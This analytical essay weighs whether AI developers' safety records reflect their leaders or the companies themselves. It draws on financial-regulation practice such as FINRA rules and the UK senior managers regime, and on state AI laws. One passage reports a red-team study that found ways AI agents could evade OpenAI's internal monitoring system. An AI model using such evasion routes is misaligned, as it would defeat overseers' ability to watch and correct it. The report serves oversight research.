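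Some of OpenAI's controls have improved since the old board left. The new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only ones of the nine developers to have published a whistleblower policy. OpenAI also scored highest for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of its own tests and used outside testers.

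Other controls at OpenAI are weak. Its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews dangerous capabilities. The company also told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The latest version of its safety framework allows it to relax requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

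OpenAI added that last provision in April 2025, about a year after the departures, and other developers made similar changes around the same time. Competition explains this timing better than the loss of particular people does. The loss of people better explains the unfinished work on controlling AI, although the staff may have left because the company's priorities had already changed. OpenAI published its first safety framework only in December 2023, so no earlier version shows what the old board would have accepted.

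### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, where Amodei was vice president of research until late 2020. They are movers, the term used for stockbrokers and garage inspectors who change employers. If they brought a lasting concern for safety with them, Anthropic should keep commitments that OpenAI drops. A firm effect would produce the same result if Anthropic's trust and internal rules restrain it. Competition for the same customers would make the two companies more alike.

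Anthropic has kept some commitments at a financial cost. It bars the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use. Decisions that cost a company money are the best evidence that it can be relied on for safety.

Anthropic has also met at least one safety goal early. In February 2026 it promised to build a method by January 2027 that could find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as its paid outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, after a comparison with the outside testers' results on biological weapons. However, the company set the goal and judged the result itself.

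Anthropic withdrew its most important commitment. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

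Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to how the reports are reviewed. Frequent revision makes a record of kept promises harder to interpret, because a company can rewrite a commitment instead of breaking it. But a policy written in 2023 was bound to contain some badly drawn thresholds that would need revising.

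Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Anthropic once restricted military use of its models and then sought defense work. The institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. When asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. But he said the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

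On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy did not require the pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the stock market filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

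The pause is evidence against the view that competition leaves developers no choice. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the pause ends up costing Anthropic, and in early December it was only days old. Anthropic also paused only general release, a smaller step than the pause in training it originally promised. It could afford this better than most developers, since it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale that month, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

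The founders' control probably made the decision easier. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes, so they can't remove the founders for giving up revenue. The same control would protect them if they abandoned a safety measure.

Anthropic scored 0.36 points above OpenAI in December 2025 and 0.38 points above it in July 2026, so the gap is small but steady. It is hard to credit this gap to the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, because a founder's effect is hard to separate from the company's. We also cannot compare their conduct at the two companies, because OpenAI had no published safety framework when they worked there.

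The gap is even harder to interpret because researchers choose where to work. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August 2024. If safety-minded researchers keep moving to the developer with the better reputation, the gap could grow even if neither company changed its leaders or rules.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a company that sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do admirable things and at other times is deeply disappointing. That seems a fair reading of the record. The sacrifices fit an explanation based on the people or the firm, while the abandoned promise to pause fits one based on competition.

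### The same retreat at four developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their systems came close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Only one other developer in the institute's index, xAI, has published a safety framework, and one reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding."

If bad apples were the main cause, we would expect some founders to keep the promise and others to drop it. We would also expect differences if firm effects were the main cause, because the four companies have very different owners and boards. One man controls Meta, a parent company owns DeepMind, a nonprofit controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Yet all four moved in the same direction within about two years, which suggests a common cause. Such a cause is part of the baseline the companies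 share, so it is visible only when they all change over time.

The wording of the changes suggests that competition drove them. In 2024 Anthropic added a provision allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In early 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted them, because one developer's precautions do much less good if the rest of the field ignores them. OpenAI added its provision that April. The institute's reviewers found in all the developers' frameworks, including Meta's, the idea that strict rules don't apply when competitors have no similar ones.

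An invented example shows why even a leader who cares about safety might insist on this condition. Suppose a pause costs a developer 10 in lost business. If every developer pauses, each gains 15 from the lower risk of disaster, but if only one pauses, the risk hardly falls and the gain is 2.

| | Cost | Gain from lower risk | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Pausing together | 10 | 15 | +5 |

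A leader who weighs these drawbacks and benefits will refuse to pause alone but pledge to pause if others do. One who never intends to pause can make the same pledge, since a joint pause may never happen. Outsiders therefore learn very little about a leader's character from a conditional pledge.

Common causes other than competition are also possible. Developers may have learned from experience that their early promises were impractical, or the first retreat may have made later ones less embarrassing. US politics also became less favorable to regulation during this period. And the leaders of the four companies are less independent of one another than they might appear, because Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI and Amodei later worked there.

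Some shared lapses have little to do with competition. Anthropic and OpenAI both used agreements that barred some departing staff from criticizing the company. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this conflicted with the company's mission and said that Anthropic was removing the terms. The institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing such an agreement in a case over a former employee's book about the company, which Meta has called false and defamatory. These agreements are common in the technology industry, so the developers may have just copied standard contracts.

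The developers also share gaps in testing. None of the nine ran human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much AI helps people do harm, for the flagship models in the index. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. These checks take time, so a developer racing to release a model has a reason to skip them. But a company with no competitors might also prefer not to pay for tests that could reveal problems with its own product.

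The institute is a participant in this debate. When it published the results, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Readers may therefore want to discount the reviewers' harsher judgments. But anyone can confirm the retreat from the pause pledges without relying on those judgments, by comparing the old and new versions of the frameworks.

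Competition explains the direction of these changes better than it explains the remaining differences between developers. In July 2026 the scores of the five founder-led developers still ranged from 0.65 to 2.66, and Meta's rose while xAI's fell. People, companies or both must account for much of that range, unless it comes mainly from differences in the companies' age, size and disclosure.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing or pausing AI development under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such call depends on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the proposals defines what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A leader who sincerely wanted a joint pause would have good reason to settle these details in advance.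 Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

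## Tracking people, companies or both

Customers, investors and regulators have to judge AI developers now, long before anyone can separate a founder's influence from the company's. Financial regulators have worked with the same uncertainty for decades. They track some risks through individuals and others through firms, and at least one of their rules combines the two.

### How finance tracks people

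BrokerCheck, the public database of US stockbrokers, lets brokers comment on entries in their own records. Brokers can also ask arbitrators to delete complaints from it. Honigsberg and Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who had complaints deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so arbitrators presumably deleted some complaints that should have stayed on record.

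The United States has no such database for executives. However, a court can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a listed company, either for a fixed period or for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to show that the person is unfit to serve. A bar generally doesn't cover private companies, which Anthropic and xAI were for most of their history.

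Britain's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, assigns responsibility in advance. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2022 they fined the bank TSB £48.65 million over a botched move to a new computer system that had locked customers out of their accounts. A few months later one of the regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failings in how he supervised the supplier.

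British firms also have to share what they know about former employees' misconduct. Before filling an important post, a firm must ask the candidate's employers of the past six years for a reference, which has to include disciplinary findings. A former employer that discovers misconduct later must correct its reference, and it can't sign a settlement that promises to keep misconduct secret.

### How finance tracks companies

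*Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) explains that the brokerage regulator FINRA mainly regulates firms. FINRA typically examines more than half of them each year and punishes those that fail to supervise their brokers. For other industries, databases such as Violation Tracker compile each company's enforcement history.

An enforcement history can't show whether a company has fixed the problem, so prosecutors who settle a case sometimes require a monitor. The monitor is an outsider, paid by the company, who reports to the government on whether the promised reforms are working, often for two or three years.

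How prosecutors explain the wrongdoing can affect whether they ask for an outside monitor. In Boeing's 2021 settlement they decided against one, partly because they attributed the deception to two pilots and not to senior management. They would probably have required one if they had seen Boeing as a bad barrel. Boeing instead reported on its own progress until 2024, when the Justice Department accused it of breaking the settlement, which Boeing denied.

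### A rule aimed at both

FINRA's Rule 4111 holds firms accountable for the people they hire. Each year FINRA compares the number of disciplinary and other risk-related entries on the records of each firm and its brokers with thresholds for firms of similar size. FINRA's *Protecting Investors from Misconduct* says the rule covers firms with a high concentration of people with significant records. FINRA can designate such a firm as restricted and make it deposit cash or securities in an account that the firm can't freely use. One industry blog likened this to expelling the firm.

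The rule drew on research about individuals. FINRA's filing, in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020), cites Egan and colleagues' finding that past offenses predict new ones up to nine years later. The rule took effect in January 2022. A firm that crosses the thresholds for the first time can avoid the rule once by dismissing brokers, which improves the firm's record but leaves the brokers free to work elsewhere.

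Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson studied where such brokers go. In 2018, FINRA proposed requiring firms to get approval before hiring brokers with substantial records, and in 2019 it proposed the restricted-firm rule. The researchers compared brokers who met FINRA's definition of high risk with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year, with similar qualifications and registrations. The high-risk brokers became significantly more likely to give up their FINRA registration after 2018. Thousands left, and 98% of them were registered with state regulators to sell insurance.

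The 98% needs careful interpretation. Nearly all of the increase came from brokers who already had an insurance license, so most of them just dropped the license that came with stricter supervision rather than changing careers. The researchers also identified insurance licenses from lists of people who still held one in 2022, so a broker who had left both industries by then would not be counted as having had both licenses. If the 98% describes only brokers counted as having both, this method partly explains why it is so high.

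The evidence that brokers leave when they can work elsewhere doesn't depend on that figure. In the year after serious misconduct, brokers with an insurance license were almost 36 percentage points more likely than usual to leave FINRA's oversight, compared with an increase of only 1.6 to 3.3 points for brokers without another registration.

Moving brokers to insurance may do little to protect customers, because most can still sell investment products. Of the former brokers working in insurance, 92% could sell annuities, while fewer than 15% could sell products such as home insurance. FINRA barred one broker in 2008 after alleging that he had sent clients false account statements, and the federal commodities regulator in effect barred him too. In 2022 he still held five types of insurance license in Florida.

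Person-based tracking can therefore look more successful than it is when it has gaps. Suppose 1,000 brokers with a 3% yearly risk of misconduct move to insurance and behave as before. FINRA would record about 30 fewer cases a year, although customers would be no safer. Those cases may not be recorded anywhere else either. When the researchers asked state insurance regulators for misconduct records, most declined, and some of the data they received covered only a few days.

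A register of AI executives would have the same problem. If it covered only large developers in the United States, an executive with a bad record could escape its coverage by joining a foreign developer or founding a small start-up. A clean record would mean little unless the reader knew which of the person's jobs the register covered.

### What AI rules require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier developers, meaning those that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary.

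| Measure | Start | Main requirements | Role of individual executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, anonymous channel for staff concerns | Receive summaries of staff concerns |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, statement of owners and business names | None beyond naming contacts for inquiries |
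| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Receive summaries of staff concerns |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, oversight by a board committee | Signed for their companies |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, so some of the promises developers once made voluntarily now have legal force. But a developer can still withdraw a promise by changing its framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

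None of the three state laws makes a named executive responsible for safety. California's law mentions officers and directors only as recipients of quarterly summaries of staff reports, and the company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires similar summaries. Illinois mainly adds an audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as covering both compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it.

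New York comes closest to tracking people, but the people it tracks are owners. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold rises to 50%, which means many filings will contain no names. The developer must file again every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information it reported changes materially. Appointing a new chief executive wouldn't by itself require a new filing unless the state asks for more information than the law specifies.

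A US law passed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally, and makes it a crime to knowingly certify a false one. No equivalent requirement exists for AI safety frameworks.

Six executives signed the voluntary White House AI safety accord, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. But the commitments are the companies', and under the text "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). President Trump called the accord morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

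In December the companies agreed to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The committee is supposed to be independent, which will be hard to achieve at Meta and SpaceX, whose founders control enough votes to replace the directors.

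### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have gone further than these rules require. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

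OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

An earlier test at OpenAI shows what such access can reveal. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports several ways an agent could have evaded it. The researchers also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Even a complete record of Sam Altman's career would not have revealed this gap. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning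 run of its most capable models.

Assessors can also compare what a company publishes with what it knows. In November METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the development of its models was speeding up. That is useful evidence about candor, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular executive is honest. Over a longer period, assessors might see what happens when a safety team objects to a release. This would be evidence about the leaders as well as the company, and much more direct evidence than their conduct in earlier jobs.

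Outsiders still have to take some of it on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it could help other developers go faster. Both companies also invited their assessors, whereas banks are required by law to admit examiners.

Even examiners with legal powers can miss a lot of wrongdoing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had staff inside Wells Fargo while employees were opening unauthorized accounts. The agency's own 2017 review found that examiners knew in 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives, but had no record of following them up properly.

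### How much weight each record deserves

Someone with both a leader's record and a company's record needs to decide how much weight to give each. In this invented example, a company called Oak hires a leader named Nash. An ordinary company under an ordinary leader has 4 violations a year. Nash ran another company for two years, during which it averaged 8 a year. Oak averaged 6 a year over the past eight years under several leaders.

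For simplicity, suppose that Nash's old company and Oak's old leaders were all ordinary. Apart from chance, the excess of 4 then belongs to Nash and the excess of 2 to Oak. But some of each excess is probably bad luck, especially in the shorter record. The standard correction multiplies each excess by a weight between 0 and 1:

**weight = years of record ÷ (years of record + k)**

**k = (typical yearly variation from chance ÷ typical lasting difference)²**

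If chance typically moves a yearly count up or down by 3, and people and companies each typically differ from the average by 1.5, then k is (3 ÷ 1.5)², or 4, for both records.

| Record | Years | Excess per year | Weight | Added to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, at the old company | 2 | 4 | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% | 1.3 |
| Oak, under earlier leaders | 8 | 2 | 8 ÷ 12 = 67% | 1.3 |

The forecast for Oak under Nash is 4 + 1.3 + 1.3, or about 6.7 violations a year. Taking both records at face value would give 10. Nash's record looks twice as bad as Oak's, but each adds the same amount to the forecast.

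The weights depend on how much people and companies really differ. If the typical lasting difference between people were 3 instead of 1.5, k would be 1 for Nash's record, its weight would rise to 67%, and it would add 2.7. The research on financial advisers suggests that people can differ more than firms do, but nobody has a reliable figure for chief executives.

Rare disasters are much harder to predict from either record. If the variation from chance is ten times the lasting difference, k is 100, so Oak's eight years get a weight of 7% and Nash's two years get 2%. Inspecting the company's controls directly then makes more sense, which is a strong argument for auditors and embedded assessors.

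The method also needs separate records for the person and the company. If a founder has run only one company, both records cover the same years, so adding them together would count the same evidence twice.

### When to judge again

A change of leader should prompt a revised forecast. If Nash leaves Oak and an ordinary leader takes over, the 1.3 for Nash drops out and the 1.3 for Oak stays. The figure for Oak might also need reassessing if Nash rewrote the company's rules or replaced its senior staff.

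Control of a company can change while the same leader stays in office. A stock market listing, a merger or a new class of shares can free a founder from the board's control, or give the board power over the founder for the first time. At Anthropic, outsiders should watch how many founders remain, because the founders' special voting share depends on that number.

Changes in incentives are harder to see from outside and can matter just as much. They include a new bonus scheme, a shortage of money, a large military contract or a competitor's release of a much stronger model. After such a change, the company's earlier conduct is a weaker guide to what it will do next. If Oak replaced its bonus scheme three years ago, only its conduct since then reflects the present company, and the weight of its record falls from 67% to 43% (3 ÷ 7).

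Departures of senior safety staff also deserve attention, particularly if several leave within a few months or the company doesn't replace them. A single resignation may have an ordinary cause, but it still matters if the successor has a smaller budget, less computing power or less authority to delay a release.

A company can also change its commitments without changing its staff. When it rewrites its safety framework or restricts an assessor's access, anyone tracking it should compare the new policy with the old one. California's 30-day rule helps because it gives outsiders a dated justification to check against later events.

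### Objections to tracking individuals

A public record can damage someone's career over a baseless complaint or something the company did. A fair register would give most weight to findings by courts and regulators, include only conduct in company roles, and print the person's reply. It should also remove old entries eventually, though perhaps not soon, because financial advisers' records remain predictive for a long time.

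Scapegoating is a harder problem. Since founder-led companies are more likely than others to dismiss the finance chief over accounting irregularities, a register that only recorded dismissals could list the finance chief but not the founder. Britain's regime partly avoids this by establishing who is responsible before anything goes wrong. But a company could still give a junior executive responsibility for safety without the power to stop a release, so any similar rule for AI would need to keep some duties with the chief executive.

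Personal penalties might also lead executives to hide problems. Regulators can reduce the temptation by punishing concealment more severely than the original failure and protecting staff who report it, but an executive who expects a career-ending penalty either way still has little reason to confess.

For AI, the hardest objection to answer is the lack of data. Most of the people running leading AI developers have led only one large company, so a score based on their record would be mostly noise. It is still reasonable to keep a dated list of what a leader promised, decided and admitted, since a future employer or board may need it.

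### Objections to tracking companies

A company can change its name more easily than a person can, and it can also change owners. For example, a search for violations by "xAI" will miss any that happen under its new name, SpaceXAI. New York's law helps by requiring a developer to disclose every name it does business under. FINRA's rule goes further. One of its measures counts brokers who used to work at firms that FINRA has expelled, so brokers who reopen under a new name bring part of the old firm's record with them.

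When companies merge, which record is more useful depends on whose rules and managers survive. If SpaceX leaves its AI business largely alone, xAI's history remains the better guide, whereas full integration would make SpaceX's own record more relevant. Outsiders can keep the two histories separate until they know how the business will be run.

High turnover can make a company's record out of date even if nothing formally changes. A developer that doubles its workforce every year soon employs mostly people who had no part in its early record. BP and Wells Fargo show that problems can outlast a chief executive, but both were old companies with established systems. For a young company, recent years should count more.

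Tracking can also penalize honest companies, because one that looks hard for incidents and reports them all will appear worse than one that doesn't look. Comparing reported incidents is therefore misleading unless someone with inside access can estimate how many each company missed.
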